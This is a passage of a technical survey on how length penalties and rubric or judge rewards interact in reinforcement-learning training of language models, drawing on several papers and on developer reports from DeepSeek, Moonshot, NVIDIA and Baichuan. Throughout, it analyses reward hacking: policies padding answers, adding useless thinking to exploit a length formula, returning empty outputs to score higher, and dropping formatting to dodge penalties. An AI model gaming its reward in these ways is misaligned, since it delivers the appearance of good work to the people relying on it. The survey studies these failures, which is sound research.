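With the all-or-nothing reward, thinking instead grew by another 37% and answers shrank by 18% compared with the standard rubric reward. Failing one of ten criteria lowers the standard reward by 0.10, but lowers the mixed reward by 0.55 if the response meets the other nine. This gives the policy a strong incentive to check its work and avoid risky additions. But the model solved no more tasks than before reinforcement learning. The AllSpark team suspects that too few responses met every criterion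 to provide a useful signal.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, designed a length term specifically to encourage thinking over answering. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base at Tencent on a mixture of prompts. Maths and science questions earned a correctness reward with no length term. For conversation and writing, a judge gave one overall score from −5 to 5 without a rubric, and the reward was:

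reward = judge score + 0.5 × format + 2 × (gap term + answer term)

The gap term is zero while the answer is at most 512 tokens longer than the thinking, and falls to −1 when the answer is 2,048 tokens longer. The answer term is zero up to 1,024 tokens, then −0.00025 times the full length of the answer, down to about −1. It therefore drops from zero to about −0.26 when an answer grows from 1,024 tokens to 1,025.

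The 8-billion-parameter model's answers to general prompts grew rapidly without the two length terms, while its thinking hardly changed. With the terms, its thinking grew too, and its answers still grew but stayed shorter. In the larger model, thinking continued to grow and answers levelled off. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence of more deliberate thinking.

The formula also rewards useless thinking. Suppose the policy writes a 3,000-token answer after 500 tokens of thinking. The length terms subtract 3.5 points. Adding 2,000 tokens of any kind of thinking removes the gap term and reduces the penalty to 1.5 points. The policy gains two points even if the answer doesn't change, which is a lot on a scale from −5 to 5.

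In a run on general prompts alone, thinking and answers both grew abruptly after about 50 steps despite the length terms, and Zeng and colleagues ended the run at around step 150. They say the added length had no substantive reasoning behind it, which suggests that policies can exploit this setup. Growth was gradual when the training mixture also included maths and science questions, possibly because the model learned useful reasoning from them and applied it elsewhere.

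The paper gives no benchmark scores for training without the length terms, so we can't tell from its results whether the extra thinking improved the answers. On Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests, the model trained on the mixture scored 84.8, compared with 71.5 for one trained only on maths and science. But that comparison measures the benefit of training on general prompts, not of the length terms.

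### Multiplying the judge's score

The strongest case for removing text without losing quality comes from a run with a learned reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with thinking switched off. It multiplies the reward model's score by this factor:

1 / (1 + α × L / average length of the group)

At the recommended α of 0.33, a response twice as long as the group's average needs a score about 25% higher to tie with one of average length. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, followed by the average number of tokens per response.

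| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1, 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, no length term | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9, 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiplied | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1, 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2, 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, no length term | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5, 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiplied | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8, 765 |

On both models, training without a length term made responses about twice as long or longer. Training with the multiplied reward scored as well or better and kept responses close to their original length. Without the length term, the smaller model wrote almost three times as much, and its AlpacaEval score fell below its starting point. These results are good evidence that most of the added text was padding, at least by the standards of the benchmarks' judges.

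Response length rose and then fell during training with the multiplier. The researchers describe the policy as first improving quality and then removing redundant text. The multiplier would encourage that order because it has more effect as scores improve.

The strength of the penalty, α, still matters. In a sweep, α = 1.0 made responses much shorter but yielded only limited gains over the starting model. Lowering α improved performance up to a point, after which it mostly allowed longer responses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* chooses α in a short trial at the start of training. For each group, the researchers check whether a response with the highest score and average length would still have an advantage of at least zero. They then use the largest α that passes this test in at least 99.9% of groups.

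That procedure would also work with a rubric, because it requires only a score for each response. But the chat runs used neither a rubric nor an answer check. A judge that gives credit for many separate criteria might reward added content more consistently than a reward model does, and α would then have to be larger to offset that.

### When removing the penalty makes responses shorter

A length term can also prevent responses from becoming too short. *BalCapRL* (2026) trains models to describe images. Without a length penalty, captions became shorter than the original model's, and one of three measures, DCScore, got worse while the other two improved slightly. The paper suggests that the model was avoiding hallucinations by saying less. Answers shrank in a similar way in the earlier experiment that rewarded only fully supported claims.

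*BalCapRL* first penalized captions when the ratio of their length to that of a reference caption was outside an acceptable range, which greatly improved DCScore. A second version masked the reward according to the same ratio and gave more balanced results and longer captions. The model still wrote short captions to avoid mistakes when there was only an upper limit, but a lower limit of half the reference length prevented this.

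Rubric training without a length term can shorten responses too. In a different project also named *AutoRubric*, a 2026 evaluation framework, responses to held-out instructions fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens over 50 training steps, while the number with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A developer who expects responses to grow and adds a length penalty by default could make such a model too brief.

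### Why an empty page can beat half a page

*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid a problem that a minimum length creates. OCRia-1 is a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes document pages. Its reward has 34 terms, all computed without a judge, either by comparison with a reference transcription or by simple rules. Two of its mechanisms depend on length. A penalty subtracts from the reward when the output is too long, and a gate scales down the credit for content when the output is too long or too short.

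For a page whose reference has 4,000 characters, they work as follows:

| Length of output | Penalty | Share of content credit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 550 characters | None | 30% |
| 550 to 2,150 | None | Rises from 30% to 100% |
| 2,150 to 5,200 | None | 100% |
| 5,200 to 6,250 | Begins to grow | 100% |
| 6,250 to 16,667 | Reaches its maximum at 9,200 | Falls from 100% to zero |

A further factor reduces the credit for runaway repetition.

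For short outputs, Rangapur and colleagues use only the gate, because a penalty could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page. They don't give an example, and a penalty that grew with the amount of missing text would not have this effect, since the empty page would lose the most. But they also require a reward term to return zero when it has nothing to compare, which suggests how the problem can happen. An empty page has no text to compare, so it would receive no penalty.

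Suppose half a page scores 0.25 for content and loses 0.30 for being short, for a total of −0.05. If the penalty is zero for an empty page, the policy scores higher by writing nothing. The gate instead multiplies the content score by a positive factor, so half of the 4,000-character page keeps about 93% of its content credit and scores 0.23. A positive content score stays positive under the gate, so an honest attempt still beats an empty page on content.

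Other terms can create the same incentive. An early version of the reward gave a middling score to any term with nothing to compare, so an empty answer received a quarter of the total. Penalizing only unfinished tables would make starting a table riskier than omitting it, so the final version also penalizes tables with far fewer rows than they should have. Rubrics with avoidance criteria carry a similar risk. In the medical example in the first section, a reply that never mentioned a dose scored 0.47 under one scoring rule just for avoiding a mistake. If a developer then penalizes incomplete replies, the policy may learn to give no reply to difficult questions.

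Rangapur and colleagues also found a problem with normalizing each reward separately, the approach GDPO recommends. They used 12 rollouts per page. If only one of them incurs a length penalty, separate normalization turns that penalty into −3.3, whether the original deduction was 0.5 or 0.005. A rare and minor fault can then count as much as a large difference in quality. In a training run with separate normalization, the policy avoided a formatting penalty by no longer using formatting marks, and the overall score fell. GDPO's maths runs were less exposed to this problem at the start, because most responses on the hardest problems were over the length limit and the penalty was therefore not rare.

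The final OCRia-1 model led the other systems in the report's benchmarks. But the report doesn't compare training with and without the length gate, so the results don't show whether the gate helped.

### Which outcome each run reached

The table groups the runs by the three possible outcomes. A run counts as padding if its responses got longer and their quality, measured outside the training reward, didn't improve enough to explain the added length.

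| Run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AudioRubrics, correctness only | Shortened reasoning, though accuracy rose |
| AudioRubrics, no length penalty | Mostly padding |
| AudioRubrics, full reward | Possibly the combined optimum |
| AllSpark, rubric only | Longer thinking and answers, partly useful and partly padding |
| AllSpark, with length penalty | Shortened reasoning with lower accuracy, and slightly longer answers |
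| AllSpark, half all-or-nothing | Longer thinking without higher accuracy |
| Zeng and colleagues, no length terms | Probably padded answers |
| Zeng and colleagues, length terms and mixed prompts | Unclear, because the value of the extra thinking is unknown |
| Zeng and colleagues, length terms and general prompts only | Padding in both thinking and answers |
| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, no length term | Mostly padding |
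| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplied reward | Possibly the combined optimum |
| *BalCapRL*, no length penalty | Shortened captions, with mixed effects on quality |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical rubric with overlong penalty | Padded answers |

OCRia-1 is missing because its report gives no lengths before and after reinforcement learning.

The two possible optima have stable or moderate lengths and good scores, but neither project measured the training reward at shorter and longer lengths. At the best length for AudioRubrics, 100 more tokens should raise the rest of the reward by 0.059, which equals the length penalty they add. That takes an increase of 0.12 in the rubric score or 6.5 points in accuracy. If responses 100 tokens longer gain more than that, the policy is stopping too early. If they gain less, and responses 100 tokens shorter lose less than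 0.059, the policy is still writing too much.

The test is even simpler for the penalized AllSpark model, because its training reward does not penalize thinking below 8,000 tokens. A researcher could make the model think for 7,000 tokens instead of 4,000 on the same tasks and have the training judge grade both sets of answers. A higher rubric score after the longer thinking would show that the model had been thinking too briefly to maximize the combined reward.

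## What developers report about their own models

The models in the controlled experiments had at most about 35 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models also train with length terms and judges, and describe in their technical reports how they combine the rewards. These reports seldom include a run without the length term, so they are better evidence of what developers choose than of what each term does.

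### Length penalties and rubrics on different tasks

Some developers never apply the length penalty and the rubric to the same response. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single GRPO stage that mixes three kinds of task. On reasoning tasks and agent tasks (where the model uses tools such as a search engine), the reward combines a rule-based outcome check, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. On general tasks, a judge scores the response against a rubric specific to the prompt.

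GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so the length penalty on a maths problem never affects the comparison between two answers to a medical question. The two rewards interact only through the model's weights, where an update that shortens maths reasoning may also shorten other responses.

How much they interact depends on how well the policy tells the tasks apart. Suppose, using the curves from the earlier worked example, that half the prompts are maths problems with a length penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, and the other half receive only a rubric score. A policy that can set a separate length for each kind does best with about 6,000 tokens on maths and as many as the limit allows on the rubric prompts. A policy that has to use one length for both does best with about 13,100. Real models presumably fall somewhere between. Separating the rewards therefore gives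 the policy no direct incentive to think less on rubric tasks, but also none to avoid padding.

There is some evidence that training a model to reason more briefly on some tasks also shortens its responses on others. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which Moonshot applied a length term to maths and programming only. Responses also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of exam questions on science and other subjects, and scores fell only marginally. These questions are closer to maths than open requests for advice are, so the result may not extend to such requests.

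DeepSeek's experience suggests that the effect of a length penalty does not fully carry over to unfamiliar tools. Its model was trained with a length penalty on agent tasks, but not with the tools used in its tool-use tests. In those tests, the model often repeats its own checks, and some attempts exceed the 128,000-token context, which lowers its scores.

The separation in DeepSeek-V3.2 is also incomplete. Some of the search-agent data consists of general requests that a judge scores with rubrics, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether the length penalty covers them. Before the mixed stage, the model also learned from text written by specialist models, one for each domain, and it could have picked up their typical lengths.

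### DeepSeek's model with a smaller penalty

DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with a reduced length penalty to find out what longer thinking could achieve. The table compares accuracy and average output length. The last column gives the gain in accuracy per extra token.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale | Points gained per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 | 0.41 |
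| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19,000 | 99.2%, 27,000 | 0.84 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2%, 18,000 | 94.4%, 25,000 | 0.60 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 | 0.34 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 | 0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 | 0.37 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21,000 | 30.6%, 35,000 | 0.39 |

Speciale scored higher on every benchmark and used 39% to 129% more tokens. On Codeforces programming contests, its rating rose from 2386 to 2701 while its output grew from 42,000 tokens to 77,000.

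These figures allow a rough check against the marginal condition. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, every thousand tokens incurs a fixed penalty, each additional token helps less than the one before, and the two models differ only in the size of the penalty. V3.2 then stops at the best length only if its penalty is at least 0.0084 per thousand tokens, the largest average gain in the table, and Speciale does so only if its penalty is at most 0.0034, the smallest. The worked example used 0.02, so even a modest penalty could explain V3.2's shorter reasoning. V3.2 could have given up some accuracy and still maximized the combined reward, because the penalty for the tokens needed to reach some correct answers would outweigh the expected gain.

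DeepSeek says it imposed stricter token limits on its official model to reduce cost and waiting time, deliberately accepting lower scores as a result.

But the comparison can't show how much, because DeepSeek changed more than the penalty. It trained Speciale only on reasoning data, without general rubric tasks, and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs from an earlier project. Training on Speciale's data with V3.2's full penalty would separate these effects.

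High scores do not necessarily require responses as long as Speciale's. In DeepSeek's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on IMOAnswerBench with 18,000 tokens, close to Speciale's score with 45,000.

### A token budget alongside a rubric that values brevity

Moonshot applied a length term to open-ended tasks as well when it trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens per response for each type of task. The trainer cut off and penalized any response that reached the maximum. Moonshot's reason was that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen responses, and outside reasoning tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the extra length.

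For tasks without a checkable answer, the model judged its own responses by comparing them in pairs using several rubrics, some general and some written by people for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot continued training the judge on tasks with checkable answers to keep its more subjective judgments grounded.

The rubric favors shorter responses even below the budget, where the length term does not. One of its three core criteria favors succinct responses that still fully address the user's intent, and discourages unnecessary detail and long lists. Two further rules prohibit opening compliments and sentences that explain why the response is good, both common forms of padding. Pairwise comparison probably also helps keep responses short, because a response doesn't earn a separate point for each fact it adds.

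Moonshot acknowledges that the rubric's ban on disclaimers and hedging may make the model sound more certain than it should. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar shift under a length penalty without such a ban, so using both might make overconfidence worse.

Moonshot reports that the budgets made the model significantly more token-efficient, but gives no figures. The rubric also rewards brevity, so lower token use could be due to the budgets, the rubric, or both.

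### Switching the budget on and off

Moonshot later found that models trained under fixed token budgets often couldn't use extra tokens on hard problems when allowed more, and kept to truncated reasoning. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* calls this length-overfitting. It complicates the test suggested earlier for the penalized AllSpark model, because a model that has lost the ability to use extra tokens won't benefit from longer thinking, even if it would have before training.

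Moonshot's remedy, called Toggle, alternates between two rewards after a set number of training steps:

- In the budget phase, a right answer earns credit only if it stays within the problem's budget. The budget doesn't apply if the policy's accuracy on that problem is below a threshold.
- In the other phase, a right answer earns full credit at any length up to the usual maximum.

The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of right answers to the problem, which Moonshot measures once, at the start of training.

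Suppose the accuracy threshold is 50%, the budget is 10,000 tokens, and five of eight rollouts are correct, with lengths of 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 20,000 tokens. In the budget phase, the first three earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the same as a wrong answer. In the other phase, all five earn 1. If only three of the eight rollouts were correct, accuracy would be below the threshold, and all three would earn 1 in both phases regardless of length.

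A correct answer that exceeds the budget earns an average of 0.5 across the two phases. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so switching rapidly between phases should have nearly the same effect as always giving such answers 0.5. Alternating could have a distinct benefit only if each phase lasts long enough for the policy to change during it, and the report doesn't give the phase length.

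Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Responses became 25% to 30% shorter on average with a negligible effect on scores, and the model repeated fewer verifications and mechanical calculations. This is stronger evidence than most developers provide, because Moonshot compared the same model before and after a stage designed to save tokens. But the test doesn't show that Toggle works better than a fixed budget.

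For K2.5, Moonshot used a budget reward on tasks with checkable answers and judge models on general tasks. As in DeepSeek-V3.2, the division was not strict, because Moonshot also added judge scores to the checked reward for coding and search agents. Correctness, a judge and a budget may therefore all apply to the same agent response. The judges assessed whether a response had an appropriate level of detail, and Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit.

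### Separate charges for thinking and answers

In the preference-training stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge model read only the final answers and not the thinking, which made up most of the text. Responses still grew rapidly, mostly because of longer thinking, and NVIDIA had to control their length. Zeng and colleagues had instead seen growth mostly in the answers.

NVIDIA compares the growth in thinking to the way DeepSeek-R1 learned to think longer to get more reward, and does not regard it as reward hacking. That is plausible, because the judge isn't given the thinking, so adding useless thinking can't directly raise the score. But NVIDIA adds that prompts of this kind usually don't need extensive reasoning, so the extra thinking may have helped very little.

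The reward for each of the 16 responses to a prompt is built up in several steps:

1. The judge compares each response with two others and scores it for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average of the two scores is the base reward.
2. A length term adds up to 0.5 for short thinking. The shortest thinking in the group gets the full amount and the longest gets nothing. A second term does the same for answers.
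3. The trainer centers both terms so that they add up to zero over the group.
4. The response with the shortest thinking gets a further 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The response with the shortest answer can earn the same bonus.

Even without the bonuses, a response with the longest thinking and the longest answer therefore has to outscore one with the shortest of each by more than a full point from the judge to win. If the judge gives the long response 4.5 and the short one 3.8, the short one wins.

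Thinking and answers have separate per-token penalties, which can differ greatly. If the responses in a group have 1,000 to 9,000 thinking tokens and 400 to 800 answer tokens, the penalty per token is 20 times as large for answers as for thinking, so a policy can't easily offset a longer answer by thinking less. But the full difference of 0.5 between the longest and shortest answers applies even when they differ by only ten tokens, the same weakness as in the Kimi k1.5 term.

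NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during this stage without a loss of accuracy. It doesn't specify whether the figure covers thinking, answers or both. The reduction was probably larger relative to training without a length term, because length had been rising rapidly under the base reward.

The released model may have kept less of the reduction in reasoning length. NVIDIA trained on checkable tasks both before and after the preference stage, with a limit of 49,000 tokens. It also used overlong filtering, which it says improved results on reasoning benchmarks. The filtering drops responses that exceed the limit instead of penalizing them, so the final stage could have lengthened the model's reasoning again.

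NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the same length terms and conciseness bonus, but has the judge compare every pair of responses and trains only with thinking switched on.

### A length bonus for adequate medical answers

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) is the closest of these reports to the medical experiments discussed earlier. Baichuan trained a 32-billion-parameter model first on tasks with checkable answers, then on open medical questions with rubrics, and finally on simulated conversations with patients. During rubric training, responses tended to "cover everything", which added redundancy and made them slower to produce and read.

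Baichuan added a length bonus for a response of L tokens:

bonus = 4 / √L if the response and its group score well enough, and 0 otherwise

It adds this bonus to a rubric score between 0 and 1 if two conditions are met. The score at the group's 0.2 quantile must be above a fixed quality threshold, and the response must score at least as high as that quantile. Under the formula, about four fifths of the responses meet the second condition, though the report's name for the quantile score, P80, could suggest that only the top fifth do. No response in a mostly poor group gets a bonus, however short it is.

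The bonus changes with length as follows:

| Tokens | Bonus | Loss from doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Meeting a criterion with 4% of the rubric's weight is thus enough to offset the penalty for going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000. The penalty per token also falls as the response grows, and at 4,000 tokens it is an eighth of what it is at 1,000. This is the reverse of an overlong penalty, because the incentive to shorten is weakest for the longest responses, which are likely to have the most to cut.

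The conditions also reward quality, because a 1,000-token response that falls just below the qualifying score loses the entire 0.13 bonus, more than it could lose however long it grew. Baichuan's algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus keeps this size relative to the rubric score.

Baichuan reports that responses on part of HealthBench became shorter while scores kept rising. It plots the results but doesn't state the size of either change. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so a rise in scores despite shorter answers is a good sign. But HealthBench and the training reward both score answers with a rubric, so the benchmark results might not reveal a flaw the two share.

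Two of Baichuan's other choices could affect padding. Baichuan removed the KL penalty so that it wouldn't hold back the reward, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a strong KL penalty kept answers much shorter. Baichuan also wrote separate judge instructions for criteria that describe undesired behavior, because the judge often decided whether the response was good or bad instead of whether the behavior was present. Without these instructions, criteria against unwanted content could have rewarded it.

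Its successor, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), also scales rubric scores to between 0 and 1, so that prompts with many criteria don't produce larger rewards. Each criterion therefore counts for less in a longer rubric. With equal weights, one of five criteria is worth 0.20 and one of 25 is worth 0.04. A length penalty of fixed size would then discourage detail more strongly on prompts with longer rubrics.

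### How much the reports disclose

| Model | Where the length term applies | Settings given | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning and agent tasks | Neither formula nor strength | Lower scores and fewer tokens than Speciale |
| Kimi K2 | All types of task | Neither budgets nor size of penalty | Better token efficiency, no figures |
| Kimi K2 Thinking with Toggle | Tasks with checkable answers | Formula without values | 25% to 30% fewer tokens, negligible loss |
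| Nemotron 3 Nano | Preference training with a judge | Formula and weights | 30% less verbosity, no loss of accuracy |
| Baichuan-M2 | Rubric training | Formula without the quality threshold | Shorter responses and rising scores |

Only NVIDIA gives enough detail to calculate how much quality a response must add to justify its length. Outside researchers can't calculate the optimum of the combined reward for DeepSeek or Kimi K2, so they can't tell whether either model reached it.

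Developers also have reason to publish the settings that worked, so failed attempts to combine a rubric with a length term are probably more common than these reports suggest. Moonshot mentions length-overfitting when it introduces its remedy, and NVIDIA describes rapid growth in length and then explains how it stopped that growth.

### Moving budgets and effort levels

A budget can also change during training. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* bases it on a low quantile of the lengths of the policy's current good responses to the same input. Only tokens above the budget reduce the reward, through this factor:

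exp(−strength × excess tokens / budget)

With a length penalty that has a budget of 200 tokens and a strength of 0.2, a 300-token response keeps about 90% of its quality score. A minimum reward limits how much good responses can lose. The penalty doesn't apply to difficult inputs with too few good responses to compare.

Unlike Toggle's fixed budget, this one changes with the policy. As good responses get shorter, the low quantile of their lengths falls, which lowers the budget and encourages further shortening. This could continue until the budget reaches its minimum, even though no response gets extra reward for being shorter than the current budget. The choice of minimum therefore matters more than the formula might suggest. A fixed budget avoids this feedback loop, but it can become too loose as the policy learns more efficient methods.

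A developer can also train one model to work at several lengths. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks at multiple levels of reasoning effort. Kimi's developer guide, *use reasoning effort*, lists the settings as "low", "high" and "max", with "max" as the default.

Developers could train such levels by giving each its own token budget or length penalty, and the behavior that maximizes the combined reward would then differ by level. Evaluators would have to test each level separately, because a model might cut its reasoning short at "low" and pad its answers at "max". A few broad levels may also let the model adjust its reasoning to the problem more freely than L1's exact targets did.
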